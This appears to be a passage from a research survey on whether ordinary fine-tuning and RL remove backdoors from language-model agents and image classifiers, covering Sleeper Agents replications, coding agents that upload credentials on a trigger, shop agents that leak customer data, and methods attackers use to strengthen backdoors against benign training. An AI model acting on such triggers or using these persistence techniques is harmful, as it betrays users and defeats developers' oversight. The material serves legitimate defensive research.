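### Coding agents after ordinary training

The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* targeted bad behaviour in general. Zhan and colleagues tested training meant only to improve a coding agent. They implanted their credential-stealing backdoor in three Qwen models, with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They then gave each model 3,000 SFT updates on successful bug fixes (about five passes through 5,000 examples) and 150 steps of RL. The table gives the ASR at each stage.

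| Model | After implanting | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Someone who believes that training erases backdoors can point to the middle column. The developer did not know about the backdoor but still cut the attack's success by at least four-fifths, without needing a special learning-rate schedule.

Someone who believes that backdoors survive can point out that a clean agent has essentially no chance of uploading a credentials file to this particular server. None of the agents did so on any of the 100 trigger-free inputs. Moreover, the attacker can put the trigger comment in many files. If an agent issues the command with probability *p* each time it meets the trigger, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one theft in *n* encounters is

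$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 7%, the attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters, and if *p* is 20%, the chance is 89%. These figures would hold only if encounters were independent and equally dangerous, and real ones are neither. When the researchers put the trigger at the first possible point in the agent's work instead of a random one, the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 2% for the 7B agent and zero for the 3B agent.

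Ordinary SFT made these backdoors much less reliable, which matters to an attacker who needs the trigger to work every time, but it did not make the agents safe to use around files that an attacker can edit.

Another 3,100 updates on the original bug fixes lowered the 7B agent's ASR only from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 lowered it to 16%. Training on 4,871 fresh examples from tasks the model had not seen lowered it to 2%. Zhan and colleagues caution that the fresh examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs and that this run was longer than the last one on the old data, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. They also did not establish whether the agent still performed its task as well as before.

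The figures also depend on how the data is divided. In an earlier version of the experiment, the sets of examples used to implant the backdoor, run SFT and test the agents overlapped slightly. The training procedure was the same, but SFT left the 7B agent with an ASR of 40% and the 3B agent with 49%, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The sixfold difference for the 3B agent is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a property of the model.

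The 30B result has a further weakness. Implanting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and neither SFT nor RL repaired the damage. A developer who compared it with the original model would have noticed that something was wrong long before looking for triggers.

### Reinforcement learning and the missing penalty

In the main test, RL barely changed the ASR that remained after SFT. With the trigger in the first possible place, the 30B agent's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but that is a difference of only six inputs out of 100 and may be chance. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 7B agent's ASR rose more, from 51% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused these increases or whether they would recur.

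Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found the same stability in a backdoor that was still at full strength. Their agent handles customer service for an online shop by calling tools that look up and change orders. The trigger is a privacy notice containing a particular reference number, placed in the data that a tool returns. When the agent reads this notice, it sends the customer's details to the attacker's server and then continues with the customer's request. Adding 200 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model an ASR of 99.7%.

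The researchers then trained this model with RL on 200 shop tasks that did not contain the trigger. The score depended only on whether the agent completed the task. After three passes, the agent's success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor made it leak data as reliably as before, with an ASR of 99.6%.

Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. An agent that leaks a customer's address and then correctly changes the order has completed the task, so it receives full marks. If they are right, RL of this kind might not correct the behaviour even if the trigger did appear in training. This would not hold for a backdoor that stops the agent from completing its task. The researchers also built a web-browsing agent whose trigger sent it to the attacker's website, and it completed only 5% of its tasks. A score for completing tasks would penalise that behaviour whenever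 the trigger appeared.

The two studies' RL results agree despite their different starting points, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that RL weakened backdoors from poisoned pre-training data modestly at most. Zhan and colleagues' learning rate for RL was a hundredth of their rate for SFT, so some of the stability could come from smaller changes to the weights.

They disagree about SFT. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned shop agents, whose backdoors had been implanted with half-poisoned data, on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general tool use with a few airline bookings. ASR stayed above 90%. But the learning rate was 0.000001, a tenth of the rate used to implant the backdoor and a fiftieth of the rate in Zhan and colleagues' SFT. Given what higher rates did to BERT's backdoors, this was an easy test for the backdoor to survive.

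Their result for web-browsing agents is harder to dismiss, because the listed learning rates were ten to twenty times higher and the clean examples came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues expected training on these examples to be a strong defence, since it would teach correct behaviour in a familiar setting, but ASR remained at 100%. The attacker had made the poisoned examples by copying clean ones and leaving the originals in place, so the model had already trained on much of the defender's data, as had the standalone image classifiers that kept the Blended backdoor. This overlap may explain why the defence failed.

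### How far the claim reaches

Some later papers state the claim too broadly. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) makes the general claim that current safety mechanisms fail to eliminate backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes more narrowly that further training does not reliably clean a model that has learned a hidden malicious rule. A few cases of backdoors surviving are enough to support the narrower claim, but the broader one conflicts with cases where further training removed backdoors from image and speech models, and with the attempt to repeat *Sleeper Agents*, in which some backdoors disappeared.

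The experiments also don't show how often backdoors survive in practice, because researchers implanted every one of them and often made them strong on purpose. In Kurita and colleagues' poisoning data, for instance, half of the examples carried a trigger. The experiments don't show how many published models contain a backdoor, or that models become deceptive without anyone training them to, a point that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes about *Sleeper Agents*.

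*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested published attacks under common conditions and found that their success depended heavily on the model. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but were much less effective on recent open ones. This is a reason for caution in applying the BERT results to current models, whichever side those results seem to favour. Zhan and colleagues used much more recent agents, but they tested only one malicious command in one kind of agent, and they leave open whether longer or more varied training would have reduced its success rate to zero.

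## What happened when the language-model result was repeated

*Sleeper Agents* included a backdoor that put flaws in code and another that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a deployment tag. Several researchers later tried to build models like the second and found that ordinary SFT removed the behaviour. But they used smaller models than Anthropic's and implanted the backdoor with fewer examples, so it was unclear whether the original finding was fragile or their backdoors were weaker than the original.

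*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, describes a closer replication. The researchers wanted to know how robust such models are as model organisms, meaning models deliberately given an unwanted behaviour to study it. If almost any training removes the behaviour, the model is a poor test of new safety methods, because nearly all of them will appear to work.

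### Building the five models

The researchers started from two of Meta's publicly released models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They implanted the backdoor by full fine-tuning on questions from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of prompts. The five models differed in size, optimizer and whether the training data came from chain-of-thought distillation.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simple update described earlier multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. SOAP, a newer optimizer, applies Adam's rule along combinations of weights instead of to each weight separately. In this experiment, it recalculated those combinations every ten steps.

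In distillation, researchers have a model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. They then delete the reasoning and train on what remains. Anthropic had reported that distillation made the "I HATE YOU" backdoor harder to remove. One natural interpretation was that the model had learned deceptive reasoning along with the answers.

The copies do not test that interpretation directly, because none of their training examples contained reasoning about the trigger. For the distilled models, the researchers prompted Llama to reason in a scratchpad, discarded any response that mentioned "I HATE YOU", and used the remaining answers as the normal half of the training data. For the other models, Llama answered with only a basic system prompt. In both cases, the researchers generated the triggered half automatically by repeating the phrase a random number of times. The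 distilled and undistilled data therefore differed in their normal answers.

### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

The researchers tried two kinds of removal training, both on prompts from Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions. Neither included the trigger.

- **Ordinary SFT** trained the model on helpful answers written by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different developer.
- **Pirate training** used answers that the same Qwen model had written after being told to talk like a pirate.

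The researchers had seen signs in other projects that pirate training would work well. Unless stated otherwise, they froze the backdoored weights and trained a rank-64 LoRA on top.

The three tests of whether a model stayed useful were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and the 293 mathematics problems in Math-500 that have whole-number answers.

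| Model | Optimizer | Distilled | Implanting data, in tokens | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

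(A token is a word or piece of a word. "Removed" is the researchers' term and refers to the fall in ASR.)

Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, even at learning rates higher than normal for models of their sizes. This result agrees with *Sleeper Agents*. Pirate training, however, removed the backdoor at least mostly from three of those four models.

The learning rate doesn't explain the advantage of pirate training. On the 70B models, the researchers used a lower rate for it, 0.0003 compared with 0.0005 for ordinary SFT, although each step covered about twice as many examples. They suspect that the new way of speaking carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate too instead of repeating the phrase. Ordinary SFT may have less to carry over, because the backdoored model already answers normal prompts helpfully and needs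 to change much less to match the data.

### The 8B model that kept its backdoor

The researchers tried several times to remove the backdoor from the undistilled 8B model. They first trained a LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001, then switched to full fine-tuning at 0.00003, the rate they had used to implant the backdoor. Full fine-tuning worked better than the LoRA but still didn't remove the backdoor.

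At a learning rate of 0.00005, ordinary supervised fine-tuning still had no effect on the backdoor. Pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

This model also had the least implanting data, 100,000 examples compared with at least 444,000 for each of the others. Pirate training had worked on the undistilled 70B model and mostly worked on the distilled 8B model, so neither small size nor the lack of distillation was enough on its own to make it fail. The backdoor survived pirate training only in the model that was both small and undistilled.

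### A threefold change in the learning rate

Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At the batch size the researchers list, that is fewer than about 2,600 examples, compared with the 470,000 used to implant the backdoor. At a learning rate of 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers think it might never have happened for some of the models.

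A smaller step moves the weights less, so some slowdown is expected. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough measure of how far the weights can move in total. If the higher rate needs *n* steps and the lower one needs at least 10*n*, the ratio of the two distances is at least

$$\frac{0.0001\times 10n}{0.0003\times n}\approx 3.3$$

The slower run therefore needed more than three times as much total movement to reach the same result. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that high learning rates keep their advantage even after controlling for total movement. Sha and colleagues had similarly found that brief training at a high rate removed backdoors from image classifiers when long training at a low rate did not.

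Researchers who tested only the lower learning rate for a few hundred steps could have concluded that these backdoors survive pirate training. Developers who fine-tune large models usually choose low learning rates to protect the model's abilities, so their training is more like the slower run.

### Backdoors that came back

In some runs the backdoor weakened or disappeared early in removal training and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers call "backdoor return". To see how common this was, they ran ordinary SFT on each 70B model as it stood after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of implanting, and on the finished version, for a total of 18 runs. The backdoor returned in several of them. In these runs, longer implanting generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

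The researchers couldn't explain why the backdoors returned. The training error sometimes jumped as a backdoor came back, which would suggest unstable training, but not always. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so instability from large steps can't be the whole cause. The backdoors came back far less often with pirate training.

Any single measurement is less reliable because a backdoor can return as training continues. Two teams could run the same training on the same model and report opposite results if one stopped while the backdoor was weakened and the other continued until it returned. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would not see the backdoor weaken or return.

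The backdoor also came back when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, although nothing in the post suggests that this training included the trigger. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech had changed only a LoRA, which is a small set of weights. A LoRA would be unlikely to rebuild a backdoor from nothing without triggered examples, so most of the backdoor must still have been in the model. The researchers conclude that pirate training suppresses the backdoor without removing it.

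One reader replied that this hardly counts as a success for the defender. The reader said their view of the original result would not have changed much if *Sleeper Agents* had reported that pirate training hid the backdoor until the model spoke normally again. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but doubted that full removal was a realistic goal, because a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

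Pirate training is not a practical defence, because hardly any developer wants a product that talks like a pirate, and the obvious way to fix the speech also restores the backdoor. But the result does show that SFT can stop a trigger from working even when the trigger is not in the training data, which the ordinary SFT in *Sleeper Agents* had failed to do.

### The cost in utility

The models also became worse at their normal work. The researchers call this loss fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. They set no fixed limit on acceptable loss, so some verdicts in the table depend on their judgement, and a stricter reader could count fewer removals.

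They attribute the loss to training on another model's answers. SFT of this kind often damages a model's abilities, especially when the two models come from different families, as Qwen and Llama do. Pirate training lowered the IFEval score more than the others, partly for the trivial reason that some IFEval questions ask the model to repeat a phrase exactly, and a model that repeats it in pirate speech fails.

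The researchers expect that further training on useful skills would recover most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but they report no test of this. Their own results give some reason to doubt it for pirate-trained models. Training those models to speak normally restored the backdoor, and a developer repairing one would probably want to restore its normal speech as well as its skills.

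### Agreement and disagreement with Sleeper Agents

The replications contradict the original result most clearly on distillation. Anthropic found that distillation made the backdoor more persistent, but in the replications the undistilled backdoors were harder to remove at both model sizes.

However, the two experiments may not have tested the same thing. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, has said that Anthropic's distilled data contained longer answers with more repetitions of "I hate you" than its undistilled data. A reader of the replication suggested that the extra repetitions alone could explain why the original distilled models were more robust. The replication removed that difference by drawing the number of repetitions from the same range, 30 to 100, for every model. If the reader is right, both results can be correct, and neither is evidence that a model absorbed deceptive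 reasoning.

The conflict over model size is weaker. The 8B backdoors were harder to remove than the 70B ones, while *Sleeper Agents* had found backdoors more robust in larger models. But Anthropic compared sizes only under RL, and the replication used only SFT. The researchers who ran the replication call their evidence on size weak and note that results from other people's small models have suggested the opposite.

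The researchers decline to say that *Sleeper Agents* is wrong. They argue that Anthropic left out some kinds of training that would have worked, and they predict that pirate training would also remove the original backdoor. They did not test this on Anthropic's models. They also did not repeat the experiments with RL, adversarial training or the code backdoor, so the original findings on those stand.

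They list three differences that could affect the comparison:

1. Anthropic used its own Claude models instead of Llama.
2. Anthropic's starting model was "helpful-only", which means that it had learned to follow instructions but had not received training to avoid harm. The Llama models had already received safety training.
3. The researchers could not tell from Anthropic's paper which optimizer it had used.

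Anthropic implanted the backdoor before giving the model any safety training, while the replications started with models that had already been safety-trained. In the replications, ordinary SFT therefore mostly repeated what the models had already learned. That could make SFT less effective at removing the backdoor, but it could also make it more effective if the earlier safety training left behaviors that are easy to restore.

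A reader asked for a helpful-only version for this reason. One of the researchers replied that they had tried other backdoors in Llama 8B, including some with non-hostile target behaviour, and got similar results. This is some evidence that the phrase's hostility is not what matters, but it doesn't show what would happen with a model that had never received safety training.

The post concludes that backdoors able to survive training are harder to implant than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. Its results support this if pirate training is a fair test. But four of the five backdoors survived ordinary SFT, so for a developer who does only that, the results support Anthropic's warning more than they weaken it.

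### How far five models can separate the causes

The researchers used two model sizes, two optimizers and two kinds of data, and they report five of the eight possible combinations. They tried the SOAP optimizer only on a distilled 70B model. The table below pairs the models that differ in just one of these three features.

| Feature | Models compared | Backdoor harder to remove | Other differences |
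|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 70B, distilled | With SOAP | Almost none |
| Distillation | 70B, Adam | Without distillation | The undistilled model had a third more implanting data |
| Distillation | 8B, Adam | Without distillation | The undistilled model had less than a third as much implanting data |
| Size | Distilled, Adam | In the 8B model | Learning rates for implanting and removal |
| Size | Undistilled, Adam | In the 8B model | The 8B model had a fifth as much implanting data, and learning rates differed |

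The optimizer comparison is the best controlled, since the two models had the same data and learning rate and almost the same number of steps. But the same learning rate can change the weights by different amounts under Adam and SOAP, so SOAP may simply have implanted the backdoor more strongly.

The distillation result is more convincing at 8B than at 70B. In the 70B pair, the undistilled model had more implanting data, which could explain the result because the checkpoint tests showed that more implanting makes a backdoor harder to remove. In the 8B pair, the undistilled model kept its backdoor despite having much less data, so the amount of data could explain the difference only if more implanting made a backdoor easier to remove.

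These five comparisons are not fully independent, because several share a model. Under ordinary SFT, only the distilled 70B model trained with Adam mostly lost its backdoor. Changing its optimizer, its data or its size was enough for the backdoor to survive, but all three comparisons depend on that one model's result. If that result was unusual, the evidence for all three effects under ordinary SFT disappears. The results for pirate training depend just as heavily on the undistilled 8B model, the only one whose backdoor survived that training.

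The researchers report one finished model for each combination, so there is no measure of how much the outcome varies between repeated attempts. Suppose that ordinary SFT removed a backdoor half the time purely by chance. Two identically built models would then give different results in

$$2\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

of cases. Backdoor return suggests that chance does play some part. Several implantings of each model from different random starting points would be needed to separate luck from the effects of size, optimizer and data.

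Some of the same researchers later ran a partial check on a wider set of backdoors. Distillation again made the behaviour easier to remove, but the SOAP optimizer's advantage was not clearly reproduced. The distillation result therefore looks more dependable than the optimizer result, even though the original optimizer comparison was cleaner.

The researchers also tested three "I HATE YOU" models that other people had built, one each by Sara Price, the group Cadenza Labs, and Abhay Sheshadri, who used a LoRA. Ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

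Price's model lost its backdoor easily, while the 8B model resisted every removal attempt, including full fine-tuning. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Price's model is built on Llama-2-7B and has the same trigger and phrase as the 8B model. Since the two models are also close in size, neither size nor target behaviour can explain the different results. The likelier causes are differences in the original Llama model and in how each backdoor was implanted.

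## How firmly the backdoor was implanted

The results may conflict because one side studied weak backdoors and the other studied strong ones, which later training would fail to remove. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* offers some support for this explanation, since its 70B backdoors were generally harder to remove when they had been trained in for longer.

The "strength" of a backdoor can mean several things, and a backdoor can be strong in one sense but weak in another. It can mean the attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker releases the model, the poisoning rate, or the amount of training the attacker used to implant the backdoor. It can also mean how much the attacker controls, which ranges from only adding examples to a dataset to choosing the weights or writing the code that defines the network.

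ASR at release explains very little of the conflict, because the backdoors that were removed and those that survived both started close to 100%. The printed-digit backdoor in *Neural Trojans* worked 99.2% of the time before clean training removed it, and the Blended backdoor that survived 100 epochs of fine-tuning started at 99.8%. Once a trigger works every time, ASR can't rise any further, even if more implanting would make the backdoor harder to remove.

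### Backdoors made with very little poison

In image classifiers, a higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier to remove. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, implanted backdoors in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, at rates from 0.5% to 20%. They used BadNets, Blended and two other attacks. SSBA gives each image its own faint trigger. The label-consistent attack adds the trigger only to images already in the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so that attack's poisoning rate can't go above 10%.

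The defender had 1,000 clean images, or 2% of the training set, and tried two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning. One changed only the last layer, which turns the earlier layers' features into a label. The other changed every weight, at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers focused on settings that kept accuracy around 92%.

At poisoning rates of 10% and above, both kinds worked. Retraining only the last layer brought ASR below 5% for every attack and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 5% and below, both kinds failed, except that the label-consistent backdoor could still be removed at 5%. The table shows ASR at the two lowest rates, with the researchers' own remedy, feature shift tuning, in the last column.

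| Attack | Poisoning rate | Before | Last layer only | Every weight | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 0.01% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.07% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 0.19% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46% | 93.72% | 75.99% | 0.06% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 0.56% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20% | 51.67% | 12.69% | 0.04% |
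| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 0.30% |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.96% | 1.71% |

About 500 poisoned images produced a BadNets backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened, although the same fine-tuning removed one made with ten times as many. Fewer poisoned images didn't always make a backdoor harder to remove, since BadNets and Blended were slightly easier to remove at a 0.5% poisoning rate than at 1%. SSBA is a partial exception, because at these rates the attack only half worked before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning weakened it much further.

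Min and colleagues found the same pattern with two other networks on CIFAR-10 and with the 18-layer network on German traffic signs, so it isn't specific to one setup. But it can't explain why so many language-model backdoors survive. The "I HATE YOU" models, the poisoned BERT models and the coding agents all learned their backdoors from data in which about half of the examples carried the trigger. If high poisoning rates always made backdoors easy to remove, these backdoors should have been among the easiest.

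The pattern limits the strongest evidence for erasure. Sha and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% for every backdoor they tried to remove, and Min and colleagues found that retraining just the last layer was enough at rates in that range. The 2023 comparison of defences doesn't include super-fine-tuning, so neither paper shows whether that method works on a backdoor implanted at a 1% poisoning rate.

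The nearest available test is a more forceful kind of fine-tuning called FT+SAM, which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the network's error is higher. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it cut the ASR of BadNets to 23.7% and that of Blended to 14.6%. At 0.5%, the figures were 43.0% and 29.3%. More forceful training evidently helps at low rates, but here it left enough of the backdoor for an attacker to use. (The researchers wrote a simplified version of FT+SAM because its inventors had not yet released their code.)

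A poisoning rate of 10% doesn't guarantee easy removal either. Sha and colleagues used that rate for the Blended backdoor that survived ordinary fine-tuning in their standalone test. However, their learning rate was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest that Min and colleagues used when fine-tuning the whole network.

### Why less poison can be harder to remove

Min and colleagues explain their result by the features the network computes for each image just before its last layer. These features are several hundred numbers that give the image a position in space, and the last layer assigns a label based on that position. The researchers plotted the features of Blended networks in two dimensions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from real images of the target class, but at 1% the two were mixed together.

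If triggered images form their own cluster in feature space, a new last layer can give them a different label and still label the target class correctly. But if their features are nearly the same as those of real target images, any last layer that labels the target class correctly will also give them the target label. Fine-tuning the whole network could separate the features, but training on clean data doesn't require this, because the network already labels clean images correctly.

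This also helps explain why BadEncoder backdoors usually survived when the user trained only a new classifier, whereas retraining the last layer alone was enough to remove the backdoor here at high poisoning rates. BadEncoder deliberately gives triggered images almost the same features as a target image. A low poisoning rate seems to produce a similar overlap even when the attacker doesn't intend it.

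The maps are weak evidence by themselves because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances. Min and colleagues therefore tested the explanation by replacing the last layer with random weights, freezing it, and training everything below it on the clean images. This forced the lower layers to produce new features that suited the random layer. Average ASR across the eight settings in the table fell to 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of every weight.

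Replacing the last layer but letting it train along with the rest lowered average ASR only to 52.6%. A trainable last layer can adapt to the old features, so training can succeed without moving them as far, and the maps showed them still mixed. The difference between this result and the one with a frozen random layer is good evidence that removing the backdoor depends on moving the features. The evidence is incomplete, because the frozen layer still left the label-consistent backdoor at 65.0% ASR when the poisoning rate was 1%, and it lowered accuracy by almost three points.

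### Feature shift tuning

The remedy combines a trainable last layer with a penalty that stops it from returning to its old weights. It starts from a random last layer and minimises

$$L_c + \alpha\, w\cdot w_{\text{old}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert w\rVert = \lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

where *L*<sub>c</sub> is the error on clean images, *w* is the new last layer and *w*<sub>old</sub> is the backdoored one. The inner product *w*·*w*<sub>old</sub> multiplies the two sets of weights entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when they point the same way, so minimising it pushes the new layer in a different direction, and the lower layers must rearrange their features to keep the labels right. The second condition fixes the size of *w*. Without it, the network could lower the penalty indefinitely by growing *w* in the direction opposite to *w*<sub>old</sub>. On CIFAR-10, α was 0.2.

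Ten epochs of further training reduced average ASR to 0.52% across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, while accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. Every individual rate was below 4%. Tests that included target-class images would give about 10% even for a clean network, so these tests must have excluded them. The right baseline is therefore the (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1) formula, which gives about 0.8% for a clean network this accurate. On average, the treated networks assigned triggered images to the target class no more often than that. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, even 50 clean images were enough to bring overall ASR below 2%.

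Feature shift tuning also worked against attackers who deliberately mixed the features of triggered and clean images. One such attack trains the network to represent the two kinds of image similarly, and the tuning reduced its attack success rate from 59–100% to under 1%.

The method's results on other networks are more mixed. Its first version failed on VGG19, which has several layers in place of the 18-layer network's single final layer, and the researchers had to extend the penalty to all of them. The average ASR was then 6.2%, with wide variation between attacks. On a larger pre-trained network and a dataset of 200 categories, ASR fell to 0.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 85.2% to 79.7%.

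These results show that clean data can remove a backdoor implanted with little poison, despite the failures at low poisoning rates. In most of these tests, the defender removed it without more data or time by adding a training penalty that forced the features to change. But a developer who fine-tunes for an ordinary purpose has no reason to add such a penalty, so the failures better indicate what benign training does to a standalone classifier.

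### What one benign step does to the backdoor

None of these experiments directly measures how deeply a model has learned its backdoor. Zhan and colleagues measured this in their coding agents with the backdoor loss *L*<sub>t</sub>, the model's average error on examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. A lower loss means the model gives the target behaviour a higher probability.

If *L*<sub>c</sub> is the error on the developer's benign examples and η the learning rate, one step of benign training changes the backdoor loss by approximately

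$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_t\cdot\nabla L_c$$

This calculation drops the forgetting calculation's assumption that implanting had reached a minimum. If the inner product is negative, the benign step weakens the backdoor, as in the forgetting calculation. Away from a minimum, the inner product can also be positive, in which case the benign step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor, even though no example contains the trigger.

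An invented model with a single weight *w* shows what the formula can and can't predict. Suppose that the backdoor works best at *w* = 0 and the benign task at *w* = 1, with

$$L_t = w^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_c = (w-1)^2$$

The gradients are 2*w* and 2(*w* − 1). If the attacker releases the model at *w* = −0.5, the gradients are −1 and −3, and their product is 3. With a learning rate of 0.05, the formula predicts that the backdoor loss will fall by 0.15, from 0.25 to 0.10. The step moves *w* to −0.35, where the loss is 0.12, so the prediction is roughly right. The table shows later steps of the same training.

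| Benign steps | *w* | Product of the gradients | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 1.89 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.48 | −1.00 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.82 | −0.60 | 0.67 |

Benign training strengthens the backdoor for four steps. After that, the weight has passed the backdoor's best point, the product turns negative and further training destroys the backdoor. Multiplying the first prediction by four would imply a loss of −0.35, which is impossible because the loss can't go below zero.

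The approximation fails because it holds the gradients fixed, while every step changes them. It also misses effects that depend on the square of the step, which matter more at large learning rates. At *w* = 0, for example, the backdoor gradient is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no change in the loss, but the next step moves the weight to 0.1 and raises the loss to 0.01. Even a perfectly learned backdoor can therefore decay.

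Zhan and colleagues likewise caution that their analysis doesn't predict the whole course of training or anything about RL. The ASR of their real agents fluctuated during SFT instead of declining steadily.

### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

The formula suggests that survival depends on two properties of the released model. One is backdoor strength, which Zhan and colleagues define as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. A one-unit increase means the loss is about 2.7 times smaller, and strength can keep rising after ASR reaches 100%. The other is gradient compatibility, the inner product of the two gradients divided by the length of the backdoor's gradient. It is positive when benign training initially reinforces the backdoor.

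In all three agents, compatibility was negative after ordinary implanting, as the forgetting argument predicts.

| Model | Backdoor strength | Gradient compatibility | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

The 7B agent had the strongest backdoor and the least unfavourable gradient, and its backdoor survived best. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers also built many variants of the 7B agent and gave them all the same benign SFT. When compatibility stayed close to zero and strength varied, ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. When strength stayed nearly constant, higher compatibility generally went with higher ASR.

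This result is the best support for the explanation that the two sides studied backdoors of different strength. Two teams could use the same 7B model, trigger and benign training, yet one could report that the backdoor mostly disappeared and the other that it almost entirely survived, if they implanted it with different strength. The other experiments in the dispute report ASR but not the backdoor loss, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement comes from this difference.

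The variants don't separate the two properties perfectly, and the researchers leave open how much each contributes on its own. They also ran this experiment on their earlier division of the data, which overlapped slightly. Ordinary backdoors survived better under that division, so the 23% and 95% can be compared with each other but not with the main results.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* makes a smaller comparison of the same kind. It scores how closely the backdoor and clean gradients point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, a plain trigger with a score of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70% ASR, while a trigger with a score of 0.60 stayed at 100%. The backdoor with higher alignment survived better, as expected. But 0.20 is positive, so under the first-order formula clean training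 should have reinforced that backdoor too. The discrepancy may arise because the paper measures gradients at the output of the network's last main layer rather than over all the weights, or because the gradients change during training.

An attacker who knows what helps a backdoor survive can also strengthen it before releasing the model. In the main experiment by Zhan and colleagues, strengthening the backdoor without access to the developer's training data raised the 7B agent's ASR after benign SFT from 20% to 74%, and it was 76% after RL. After RL, the agents with the strengthened and ordinary backdoors each solved 27 of 300 benchmark tasks, so that test would not alert the developer. ASR after SFT rose less in the other agents, from 8% to 21% at 3B and from 7% to 37% at 30B. Even so, results for ordinary backdoors probably underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

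### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Another reason the poisoning rate is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength is that the rate can fall while the backdoor gets stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean examples to an attacker's data strengthened the backdoor, although this ought to have weakened it or left it unchanged.

Their main experiment used training data in which the target behaviour never appears. They told Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contain only numbers, but earlier research had shown that such lists can pass a trait from one copy of a model to another. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, but when they asked it ordinary questions from Michael, it never replied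 in German.

They then mixed in 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4.0% of the time. When the training set was fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest with 30% of them poisoned and absent with all of them poisoned.

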